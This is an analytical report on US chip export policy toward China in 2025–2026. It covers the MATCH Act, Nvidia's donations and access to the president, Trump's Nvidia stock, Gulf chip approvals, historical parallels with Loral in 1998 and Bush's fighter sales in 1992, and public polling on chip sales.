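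Lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. The Senate text would have required a licence to service machines at designated Chinese factories and set a policy of refusing such licences. A narrower version that appeared within weeks kept the licence requirement but dropped the policy of refusal, Freifeld reported for Reuters that month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Lawmakers also removed a countrywide ban on one kind of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The Senate text still had the policy of refusal in late November, but the package agreed on 3 December contains the softer rule.

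The timing of the lobbying helps show who won the concession. The Dutch foreign minister said publicly on 25 November that his government aimed to stop the bill, and Dutch ministers had raised it in Washington. But the softer rule had existed since April, so negotiators already had an alternative that did not depend on this later lobbying. Administration officials had also given technical advice on the bill. Lobbying by ASML, Tokyo Electron and the Dutch government before April may have produced the narrower version.

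ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be more than €4.5 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of ASML's Chinese service revenue as only $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Dassen's figure probably includes sales of new machines that customers would not buy without a promise of maintenance, so it is an upper estimate of what the concession is worth. The concession lets ASML apply to BIS for licences case by case, and BIS could still refuse every application.

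### Does selling keep China dependent?

Nvidia's main argument is that selling chips to China serves American security better than withholding them. Huang says China has about half of the world's AI researchers, the second-largest computing market and some of the leading open-weight models. If those researchers write their software for Nvidia's chips, the argument goes, they have to keep buying them, and others who use their models have a reason to buy American chips too. The revenue also pays for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead.

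On this view, a ban removes Huawei's best competitor from the Chinese market. Huawei can then sell to customers who would have preferred Nvidia, use the income to improve its chips and eventually offer them abroad as its own standard. The Hill's *Unusual Senate duo presses Nvidia on plans for new Shanghai facility* reports that Huang said in May 2025 that export controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, energy and the government support" to develop faster, and that Nvidia had been losing market share in China for four years. The Business Times judged the point about Huawei to be the strongest argument against controls, and one that outlasted the scandal around Huang.

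Supporters of controls reply that China intends to replace American chips whatever the United States does, so sales would only help China's AI companies and armed forces in the meantime. They also cite testimony that controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips. Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, similarly expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build a domestic industry and then push the company out of the market.

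China's response to the H20 is evidence against the dependence argument, which implies that China should have bought Nvidia's chips when it could. In summer 2025 Huang persuaded Trump to let the H20 back into China in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia expected sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in one quarter if restrictions eased, but it reportedly stopped producing the chip after the Chinese government banned it. Huawei therefore had some protection from Nvidia at that point that did not come from American controls.

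Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips continued. Eastland reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, even though it had stopped selling the H200 there and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. At that rate it would make just under $10 billion a year, about a fifth of Huang's estimate of the market. Some Chinese buyers evidently still prefer Nvidia or cannot get enough domestic chips. This supports Huang's claim that customers want his products, but it does not show that selling to them holds back Huawei.

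China's equipment purchases are better evidence of where its dependence lies. Its manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are thought to be running. These machines use older technology than the extreme ultraviolet ones that ASML cannot sell to China, but Chinese factories can still make advanced chips with them, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. This process costs more and yields fewer good chips. China's effort to replace Nvidia therefore still relied on a European company.

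The evidence is mixed on what would have happened without controls. American limits took effect in October 2022, before most of these purchases, and Huang can fairly say that they gave Chinese companies a reason to invest. But Beijing's response to the H20 suggests that by 2025 it would not give up that investment in exchange for a weakened chip. Beijing might have responded differently to an offer of Nvidia's best chips, but those would also have helped Chinese AI developers most.

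Another problem with treating China's dependence as a source of security is that it gives Washington influence only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply, and Nvidia has opposed most proposals to do so. ASML's machines are a stronger source of influence because China cannot easily replace them and needs the company to keep them running. Even so, critics of the MATCH Act warn that a servicing ban could push Chinese firms to take the machines apart and copy them.

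A company gains most from a protected market if it can make enough good chips to fill it. Huawei's costly production process suggests that its supply is still limited, so restrictions on chipmaking tools and servicing reduce what it can gain from Nvidia's absence. Nvidia's argument is therefore strongest against a ban on chips that leaves the tools on sale. The three bills in the defence package restrict both chips and tools, but the weakened servicing rule makes the combination less effective.

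## Donations, personal access and business ties to the president

In October 2025 Nvidia pledged $25 million towards President Trump's planned White House ballroom. Two months later Trump allowed the company to sell its H200 chip to China. The pledge does not appear in Nvidia's quarterly lobbying figures. Congress and the Justice Department looked into a similar sequence of events in 1998, after President Clinton approved a satellite export to China by a company whose chairman was a leading Democratic donor.

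### The Loral satellite, 1998

Loral, an American satellite maker, lost a satellite in February 1996 when the Chinese rocket carrying it exploded. Insurers wanted outsiders to check China's explanation of the explosion, so Loral led a review by several satellite companies. The reviewers sent their report to the Chinese before Loral consulted the State Department. Rockets that launch satellites share much of their technology with long-range missiles, and in May 1997 a classified Pentagon study reportedly concluded that Loral and another company, Hughes, had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles. CIA analysts at the time saw no such problem. The Justice Department began a criminal investigation that September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair.

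Loral meanwhile wanted to export another satellite, Chinasat-8, for China to launch and use. Congress had suspended satellite exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but the president could waive the suspension in the national interest.

On 5 February 1998 Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, attended a White House dinner for the British prime minister. A week later Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, warned Clinton that prosecutors thought a waiver "could have a significant adverse impact" on any case against Loral. The next day a Loral vice-president wrote to the White House that the company would lose the contract unless it got a decision almost immediately, and mentioned that Schwartz had intended to raise the issue at the dinner. Clinton granted the waiver on 18 February. This account comes from CBS News' *Papers*, which draws on White House documents.

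Schwartz had given the Democrats more than $600,000 in the 1996 election cycle, making him the party's largest individual donor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Loral Chief Denies Seeking Favors Through Donations*. He called the suggestion that he had traded donations for favors "just untrue", and Berger said politics had played no part.

The documents also contained evidence in Clinton's favour. His security advisers had concluded that the satellite would not help China's armed forces, and the White House counsel noted that nobody above the Justice Department's criminal division had objected. Other manufacturers, including Hughes and Lockheed Martin, also benefited from the 13 waivers that Clinton and his predecessor issued for 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998. Loral's waiver was unusual because prosecutors were investigating the company at the time.

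The Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly found no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced Clinton. Its chief, Charles LaBella, wrote in 1998 that the matter "likely did not merit any investigation". He still recommended an independent prosecutor because the allegations involved the president, but Attorney General Janet Reno refused to appoint one. In January 2002 Loral settled the separate export case without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend at least $6 million on compliance, and the Justice Department ended its criminal investigation.

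Congress acted before these results. The first press reports appeared in April 1998, and on 20 May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban exports of American satellites to China. Negotiators on that year's defence bill rejected the ban and instead gave satellite licensing, which Clinton had moved to Commerce in 1996, back to the State Department. The change took effect on 15 March 1999 and covered satellites for buyers worldwide.

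The rule treating all satellites as munitions lasted more than 15 years. The defence bill for fiscal 2013 removed that requirement, the State Department said in the Federal Register (2014). Commercial communications satellites left the munitions rules on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce.

The donations alone probably would not have produced the 1998 law, because Congress had also heard that American companies had helped China's missile programme. But the suspicion of a favour made Commerce's handling of satellites harder to defend, and the stricter licensing also applied to manufacturers that had donated nothing.

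### Nvidia's gifts, meetings and chip decisions

- January 2025: Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. When Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Jensen Huang about the gift under oath, he replied "I believe we did", according to Scripps News.
- Early April 2025: Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. The White House then put planned limits on the H20 chip on hold. One unnamed source told NPR, whose report Michigan Public (2025) carried, that this followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centres.
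- Later in April 2025: The administration blocked H20 sales to China after all.
- 13 May 2025: BIS stopped applying the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: Huang met Trump at the White House, and the administration lifted the H20 restrictions, Fortune (2025) reported.
- August 2025: The administration granted H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue.
- October 2025: Nvidia pledged the $25 million for the ballroom. Trump held a dinner to thank donors, and Nvidia's representatives were on a guest list that CBS News' *What donors to Trump's White House ballroom stand to gain* obtained.
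- 3 December 2025: Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025).
- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25% going to the government.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: Trump telephoned Huang and asked him to join the presidential trip to Beijing. During the summit, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* (2026).
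- 19 November 2026: BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips.
- 23 November 2026: Nvidia's board reinstated Huang at Trump's urging.

Huang has given two accounts of the gifts under oath. At the public Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he denied paying for the Mar-a-Lago dinner. He said he was in Florida to receive an award and that Trump invited him after hearing he was there. He said the ballroom gift was "not for President Trump's ballroom. For the United States' ballroom".

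Huang had given the other account two days earlier, in the closed House interview. His answers there are publicly known only through members who were present. Gregory Meeks said Huang had testified that the administration solicited the ballroom donation. Meeks also said Trump asked for it personally, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's Huang said Trump solicited donation for ballroom*. Brian Mast said Huang had called the contribution an "honor", according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026).

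Nvidia had asked for its donation to remain anonymous, but the Washington Post obtained the donor list and published it in October 2026. The list showed $333 million in private gifts, about half from companies with federal contracts in Trump's second term or from their executives. According to *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25mn for Trump's ballroom, Washington Post reports* (2026), Nvidia told Reuters that its support for the country was "independent of any business interests", and the White House dismissed "fake conflicts of interests". Anonymity would have hidden the gift only from the public, since the White House had asked for it and invited the company to the dinner.

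The pledge came after the H20 licences and before the H200 decision, so it could have been thanks for the first, an inducement for the second, or neither. The events of April 2025 are harder to reconcile with the idea that Nvidia was buying favours. By then Nvidia had donated to the inauguration, Huang had dined with Trump and the company had reportedly promised new investment, yet it lost its H20 sales within weeks. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also went against Nvidia.

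Microsoft and Amazon also donated to the ballroom, but unlike Nvidia they supported the GAIN AI Act, which the White House helped to remove from the defence bill in December 2025. Microsoft gave $10 million and Amazon gave $5 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump White House ballroom donor list revealed*, and both were on the White House's list of donors by October 2025. Nvidia had given more than either, but it had also lobbied harder on the act, and Trump had his own reasons to oppose it.

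Huang had ready access to the administration before the ballroom pledge. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Nvidia "a national treasure" and invited him to call whenever he needed the president. Huang said the administration was available "every single time I called", according to The New Republic's *Trump's New Best Bud Is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang—for Now*. Mast said Huang had testified that he spoke with Trump only "maybe once or twice a quarter". Both statements can be true if most of the calls went to Lutnick and other officials.

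### The president's shares

Trump's investment accounts held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026). The range is wide because federal disclosure forms require only broad bands of value. The accounts bought or sold the stock more than 100 times between January 2025 and September 2026. The Financial Times estimated that Trump had about 370,000 shares at the end of September, according to The New Republic's *Entire Trump Family's Web of Ties to Nvidia Exposed* (2026).

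When Huang returned on 23 November, Nvidia's stock rose more than 30% and Trump's holding gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million in a day. Forbes puts Trump's fortune above $6 billion, so even the highest estimate of his Nvidia stock at the end of 2025 is only about 1% of his wealth.

The White House says that outside institutions manage the portfolio and copy indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades. The president's son Eric Trump called the arrangement a "blind trust", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Democrats accuse Trump of stock trade corruption* (2026). In an ordinary blind trust, an independent trustee runs the investments and the owner does not know what they are. But a White House spokeswoman said in February 2026 that the president's children managed his trust. Trump himself signed the disclosure form that listed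 his Nvidia trades for September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump bought up to US$265,000 of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows* (2026).

The claim that the accounts follow an index is easier to believe. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, so any broad American index fund holds a lot of its stock. Trump's accounts made 3,642 trades of all kinds in the first three months of 2026, which looks more like a computer program adjusting a portfolio than a person picking stocks.

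Journalists and campaigners have compared the dates of the trades with chip decisions. The anti-corruption group DeKleptocracy found a purchase of $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia stock on the day before the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The Financial Express' *Trump bought up to $5 million in Nvidia shares*. By then, Commerce had already told reporters that it planned to replace the rule. The group also counted 159 trades within three days of important policy decisions in 2025. Trump's accounts made around 2,100 trades in AI-related companies that year, or about eight per trading day, so many would have fallen close to a decision by chance. The reported figures are not enough to tell whether 159 is more than chance would produce.

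NOTUS reported another purchase, worth between $500,000 and $1 million, on 6 January 2026, a week before Commerce published its H200 rule. Trump had announced the H200 sales four weeks earlier, so a buyer in January could have known about them without inside information. IBTimes UK reports a third purchase, on 10 February, before a commercial deal between Nvidia and Meta that it wrongly presents as a regulatory decision.

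The evidence of improper trading is weak, but Trump has a conflict of interest even if he never chose a trade, because he can make decisions that raise the value of shares he knows he owns. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer from 2005 to 2007, told CBS News that the federal law against officials taking part in matters that enrich them does not cover the president, the vice president or members of Congress. Painter wants Congress to change that.

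### Other officials and the Trump family's companies

CBS News also found that Trump appointees held Nvidia stock. Some of the largest holdings belonged to ambassadors, who have no vote on chip licences. Melinda Hildebrand, the ambassador to Costa Rica, reported holding between $5 million and $25 million of the stock and sold it in November 2025.

The holdings at Commerce and Treasury are more directly relevant to chips. Several senior advisers at Commerce reported selling large positions in 2025. Lutnick disclosed no Nvidia stock, but Cantor Fitzgerald, the Wall Street firm he used to run and his sons now control, held about a million shares for its clients, who would receive most of any gain. Treasury Under Secretary Erin Browne, whose department helped direct the November 2026 remote-access rule, sold $250,000 to $500,000 of Nvidia stock before the Senate confirmed her in August 2026.

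More than two dozen members of Congress also reported trading Nvidia stock in 2025, according to NOTUS. The family of Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes Nvidia, bought it ten times that year. The investment evidently did not stop Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, from embarrassing the company. He told reporters that Vance had called Nvidia's board to urge Huang's return, according to Hindustan Times.

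Talking Points Memo's *Is the Bigger Nvidia Risk National Security* reported that The New York Times had found "nearly a dozen" companies with Trump family connections that would benefit from deals with Nvidia or a rise in its stock. Eric Trump co-founded American Bitcoin, which is part of a larger company, Hut 8. Hut 8 has announced a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease for the first phase of a Texas data centre where Nvidia will rent computing capacity, according to Business Today's *Trump's sons, Nvidia and AI boom* (2026).

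Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, a firm that has invested in at least five companies that Nvidia also backs, including SpaceX and the data-centre builder Crusoe. The firm says he does not sit on its investment board. Nvidia says its stakes are a small part of the capital such companies need. The Daily Beast's *Sex-Mad CEO Scandal Takes Shocking Trump Family Twist* reports both responses.

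These investments give the family a reason to want Nvidia to do well, but most of them depend on American data centres and start-ups. Sales of H200s to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. The family's interests are therefore more relevant to Trump's effort to bring Huang back than to the H200 licences.

### Chips for the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the administration approved exports of Blackwell chips, which China cannot buy, to G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each company could purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000 of them, subject to security and reporting conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Meeks and Warren put the value at about $1 billion in their December letter to BIS, Fox News reported. The Biden administration had declined to give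 the UAE such chips because it feared they would reach China.

Four days before Trump's inauguration, a firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million, The Wall Street Journal reported. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family owns with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Tahnoon is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and he chairs G42, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Weiss (2026) reported that two of his lieutenants signed the contract. Half of the money was due at once, and up to $187 million of that would have gone to the Trump family, according to *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026).

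A second transaction followed in May 2025, when MGX, an investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, said it would use World Liberty's digital token to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a token holds the dollars that back it and can earn interest on them. About two weeks later, the White House agreed to let the UAE have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The New York Times interviewed more than 75 people about the two deals and presented no direct evidence of a link, according to Common Dreams' *'Incredible Corruption': Blockbuster Report on Trump Crypto Grift Leaves Observers Stunned*.

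World Liberty acknowledged the $500 million sale but said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in it, and called any connection with chips "100% false". *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Trump told journalists "I don't know about it" and said his sons were handling the business. Even if he did not know about the sale in January 2025, MGX's use of the token was public by the time the White House agreed to the chips deal.

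Both governments say the chip approval resulted from a wider partnership. Sheikh Tahnoon had met Trump at the White House when the UAE announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States. The Emirati ambassador attributed the approval to "sustained engagement between both governments" and pointed to his country's investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) describes a policy of "compute diplomacy", in which the administration uses chips to draw Gulf states closer to the United States.

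The Saudi approval supports this explanation because Humain received the same number of chips on the same day, and no reports describe a Saudi stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump family has other business in Saudi Arabia, and because officials may have wanted to treat two neighbouring allies alike, whatever their reason for approving chips for the first.

The terms of the May deal weaken that explanation. Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, said the administration had told the UAE it would get unlimited chips before the UAE had made "a single concession in return". A government that wanted investment and security promises would normally secure them first. Poor negotiating can have innocent explanations, but the order of the commitments is the sort of evidence that would distinguish a favour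 from a bargain. The records of the negotiation are not public.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen said Trump might have made the same decision without the payments, but "we've got no way to know that". The suspicion is still stronger here than over Nvidia's gift to the ballroom, because the investor chairs the company that received the chips, the money was far larger, and some of it reportedly reached the president's family.

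### Do donations buy votes or access?

Political scientists have studied the political influence of money mainly in Congress. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and lawmakers' votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's position. These studies are hard to interpret because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

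Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with a randomised experiment, published as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others that they were constituents. Senior policymakers were available between three and four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Because the offices were assigned at random, the difference must have come from the information about donations.

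The experiment measured who got a meeting but not whether the meeting changed a decision. It also concerned ordinary donors, whom a congressional office could easily turn away. Huang runs one of the world's most valuable companies, and a president negotiating over chips would probably want to hear from him even without a donation. Nvidia's gifts may therefore have added little to his access.

Studies of whether money changes lawmakers' votes are a poor guide to export licensing, because lawmakers vote in public, often on party lines, and many voters care about the result. A licensing decision affects one company, is made in private and may depend on one person. If money changes policy at all, it should do so more easily in licensing, but the secrecy also keeps researchers from collecting the data to test this.

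### What would prove influence

To win a bribery case, prosecutors must show that someone offered a gift in return for an official act. Messages or testimony from a participant could show this. According to Meeks, Huang admitted routinely deleting his messages, including those with Trump, and promised to preserve them from now on. *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that before the interview, Mast expected Huang to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, over his conversations with Trump. House Democrats have promised further investigations when they take control in January. They may have less evidence than the Loral investigators, who had the White House's memos and Loral's letter.

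Evidence short of a confession would also help. If Defense, State and Energy had all recommended refusing the H200 licences and the White House had overruled them, that would show who made the decision, but not why. A list of the companies that the White House had asked for ballroom money would be more useful, because it would make it possible to check whether those that refused fared worse. A company with a decision pending may give to avoid a penalty, even if no official mentions one. The gift would then be evidence of the president's power over the company rather than of its influence over him.

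BIS's January 2026 rule covered Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, including AMD's, though AMD is not among the largest ballroom donors that Hindustan Times listed. A favour to Nvidia alone would have been easier to arrange through individual licences.

Trump's trade aims could also explain the H200 decision. He was negotiating with China, and he wanted a share of the sales. The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation* reports Meeks's claim that Huang said Trump first asked for 50% of the H200 revenue and Huang bargained him down to 25%. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Trump was simply repaying a donor.

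Based on Nvidia's forecast of H20 sales, the government's 15% share would have been worth $300 million to $750 million a quarter, many times the ballroom gift. The H20 licences actually produced about $60 million in sales, 15% of which is $9 million.

The trade explanation also has a weakness. If Trump offered the chips as a concession, Beijing did not value them much, because it restricted its companies' purchases. Trump may instead have believed Huang's argument that selling to China would hold back Huawei, or he may have cared about Nvidia's share price. Either way, Huang's access would have mattered because it let him make his case directly to Trump, without having to pay for a decision.

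These explanations also have to account for Trump's continued refusal to let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China after the ballroom pledge, even though Nvidia would have gained far more from those sales. A president trading chips for gifts could have asked for more money to allow them. But Trump had a political reason not to, since he had repeatedly said in public that China should not have Blackwells.

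## Voters, jobs and the stock market

George H. W. Bush was courting factory workers in two states he hoped to win when he approved two large fighter sales in September 1992. Donald Trump was worried about the stock market when he pressed Nvidia to take Jensen Huang back in November 2026. Arms makers and chipmakers both argue that exports help the economy, but arms and chip exports benefit different people, who put pressure on different parts of the government.

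### Fighters for Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, 1992

In 1992 President George H. W. Bush was running for re-election in a weak economy and trailing Bill Clinton. On 2 September he visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth, Texas, and announced that Taiwan could buy 150 F-16 fighters, a sale worth about $6 billion. The Pentagon was buying fewer aircraft after the Cold War, and in July the company had said it would cut about 5,800 jobs at the plant. On 11 September Bush went to the McDonnell Douglas factory in St. Louis, Missouri, and announced the sale of 72 F-15s to Saudi Arabia, worth about $9 billion with weapons and support.

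McDonnell Douglas had campaigned for the Saudi order with its unions and suppliers, mostly on the issue of jobs. By the company's own estimate, the order would support about 40,000 jobs nationwide, roughly 7,000 of them in the St. Louis area. That estimate included workers at suppliers, many of which also had other customers. But the threat to the factory was real, because the US Air Force was nearing the end of its own F-15 purchases.

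Both sales went against long-standing policy. In a joint statement with China in August 1982, the Reagan administration had said that arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity and would gradually fall. Earlier that year it had refused to sell Taiwan a more advanced fighter. When the Carter administration sold Saudi Arabia its first F-15s in 1978, it had assured Congress that they would be equipped for air defence and not for bombing. Most of the 72 aircraft that Bush approved were built for ground attack.

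Bush had security reasons as well. China was buying modern Su-27 fighters from Russia, Taiwan's air force was ageing, and France was willing to sell it Mirages if the United States refused. Saudi Arabia had just fought alongside the United States against Iraq. These reasons might have persuaded him eventually, but they do not explain why he approved both sales within ten days, or why he announced them to the workers who would build the aircraft.

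The sales did not clearly help Bush. He won Texas by about three points and lost Missouri by about ten. Clinton opposed neither sale, so a worker who cared only about the orders had no reason to prefer Bush. The campaign probably had more influence on the policy than on voters.

### Do legislators vote for local defence jobs?

Political scientists have studied this question mainly through votes on weapons for America's own forces. James Lindsay's *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990) found that the general political views of members of Congress explained their votes on strategic weapons much better than the money the weapons brought to their constituents. Richard Fleisher's *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senate Voting on the B-1 Bomber* (1985) had reached a similar conclusion about senators' votes on the B-1 bomber.

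These results are hard to interpret. Places with many defence workers tend to elect politicians who already favour military spending, so in a statistical study, some of the effect of jobs may appear to be an effect of ideology. Contractors also spread their suppliers over many states, so most members of Congress have something at stake. Finally, looking only at votes can miss earlier influence. A member who wants to protect a local factory may choose not to sponsor a resolution against a sale, or may privately ask the president to approve it.

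Arms sales offer less evidence of whether local jobs influence legislators, because Congress rarely votes on them. In June 2019 the Senate voted against the emergency sales to Saudi Arabia and its neighbours. The vote followed party lines fairly closely, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. Chris Murphy, one of the leading opponents of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, represents Connecticut, whose factories build jet engines, helicopters and submarines. One senator proves little, but such cases should be rare if local jobs have a strong effect.

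The 1992 sales suggest that defence jobs influence presidents more than senators. A senator from Missouri has one vote out of 100 on a resolution, while a president can approve the order alone. A few large states can also decide a presidential election.

### Few American factories depend on chip exports

Chipmakers can't easily make the argument that McDonnell Douglas made. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. Nvidia employs designers and engineers in the United States, but their work serves every customer, so losing the Chinese market would not close a plant the way losing the Saudi order might have.

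When customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, refusing a licence may not reduce production, and mostly changes who gets the chips. After the administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to other products. Sims reported in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that by July, when the administration let sales resume, TSMC's plants were full and making more H20s could take nine months.

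Ro Khanna, whose district includes Nvidia, has been one of its critics during the scandal over Huang, so local interest has not protected the company in Congress either.

Makers of chipmaking equipment have a better claim to speak for American factory workers. Applied Materials builds machines in Texas, Lam Research has large operations in Oregon, and both have sold heavily to China. A legislator protecting these jobs could vote for the MATCH Act, which would hold the companies' foreign competitors to the American export limits. Loosening those limits would help the companies more, but it would face resistance within the administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

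New factories may create another local interest in exports. TSMC began making Blackwell wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips, in Arizona in October 2025, and Nvidia's partners Foxconn and Wistron planned to assemble its AI computers in Texas. For now, American demand is enough to keep these plants busy, so they don't need sales to China, which cannot legally buy Blackwells. If American demand fell, workers in Phoenix or Houston would have a reason to want exports, and their representatives could use the 1992 argument. The argument would be more persuasive for sales to the Gulf, which the administration already allows, than for sales to China.

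Other workers gain when chips stay in the United States. Madhani and Rugaber of the Associated Press reported in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026) that building data centres has raised wages for electricians and plumbers. Consumers have an interest too, because demand for semiconductors has pushed up the prices of game consoles, phones and laptops. Neither group has campaigned on export licences, and most people in both probably don't know the licences affect them.

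### Polls on selling chips to China

Pollsters have asked Americans about chip exports at least twice since the H200 decision, and a majority favoured restrictions both times. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, commissioned the more detailed poll from YouGov. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports the other. Neither sponsor is neutral, since American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China and the institute advocates caution in developing AI.

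| Sponsor and date | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Compass, 1–5 May 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Selling AI chips to China | 58% sell none; 33% sell only less advanced chips; 9% sell the most advanced |
| AI Policy Institute, 18 June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | Higher priority for advanced AI chips and technology | 64% restrict sales when security requires it; 25% help companies sell more; 11% not sure |
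| Same poll | Same | AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% support; 13% oppose; 21% not sure |
| Same poll | Same | MATCH Act | 63% support; 14% oppose; 23% not sure |
| Same poll | Same | Chip Security Act | 60% support; 15% oppose; 24% not sure |

American Compass asked its question in two steps. YouGov first told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips and gave them arguments for selling chips to China and for banning sales. The argument for selling was that American companies would lead the Chinese market and the United States would gain a strategic advantage. The argument for a ban was that the United States should keep the biggest possible lead and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. After choosing a side, respondents heard arguments for and against a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, and could switch to it.

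The opening question leans slightly towards a ban, because it rebuts only the argument for selling. Respondents also had no "not sure" option. The second step is fairer and more useful, because the compromise resembles Trump's H200 policy. Presumably 42% would accept H200 sales, counting both those who chose the compromise and those who would sell the most advanced chips. Only 9% would sell China the chips that the AI OVERWATCH Act bans. The public is therefore much closer to agreement on Blackwells than on the H200.

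Sixty-seven per cent of Republicans wanted to sell China no AI chips at all, compared with 55% of independents and 50% of Democrats. Trump's policy therefore went against the wishes of most voters in his own party, at least by May 2026. Younger voters were more permissive. Only 39% of the youngest group, born between 1997 and 2006, wanted a full ban, though that group had just 122 respondents.

The wording of the AI Policy Institute's poll makes the bills easy to support. It described the AI OVERWATCH Act as strengthening congressional oversight of exports to "countries of concern", without mentioning the ban on Blackwell-class chips, lost revenue or the objection that China would build its own. It also asked respondents to choose between restricting sales "when needed" for national security and helping companies sell more. Someone who thought the H200 was harmless could choose the security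 option and still approve of selling it. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, said in its *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) that voters see advanced chips mainly as a matter of national security. The answers are consistent with his claim, but this wording was unlikely to produce any other result.

Polls on related questions also show support for restrictions. About seven in ten Americans would prohibit companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, according to a Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos poll reported in NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 53% said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese ones and 10% said they should. Another 36% were not sure, which suggests that many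 people have no settled view and will say so if given the option. In June 2024, 63% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries should be illegal, TIME reported in *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

Most Americans do not want a general break with China, however. In the Chicago Council's poll, 62% of respondents opposed a large reduction in trade, and two-thirds of American Compass's respondents wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi Jinping that would increase economic cooperation. Even among the respondents American Compass classed as most hostile to China, 55% wanted a deal and 24% wanted a harder line. A president could reasonably think voters would forgive some chip sales as part of a broader agreement.

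Polls on AI in general don't measure support for export controls. In October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Slightly under half called competing with China a highly important goal for the government. Someone who wants AI to slow down might support an export ban because it would slow Chinese developers, or might not care where the chips go.

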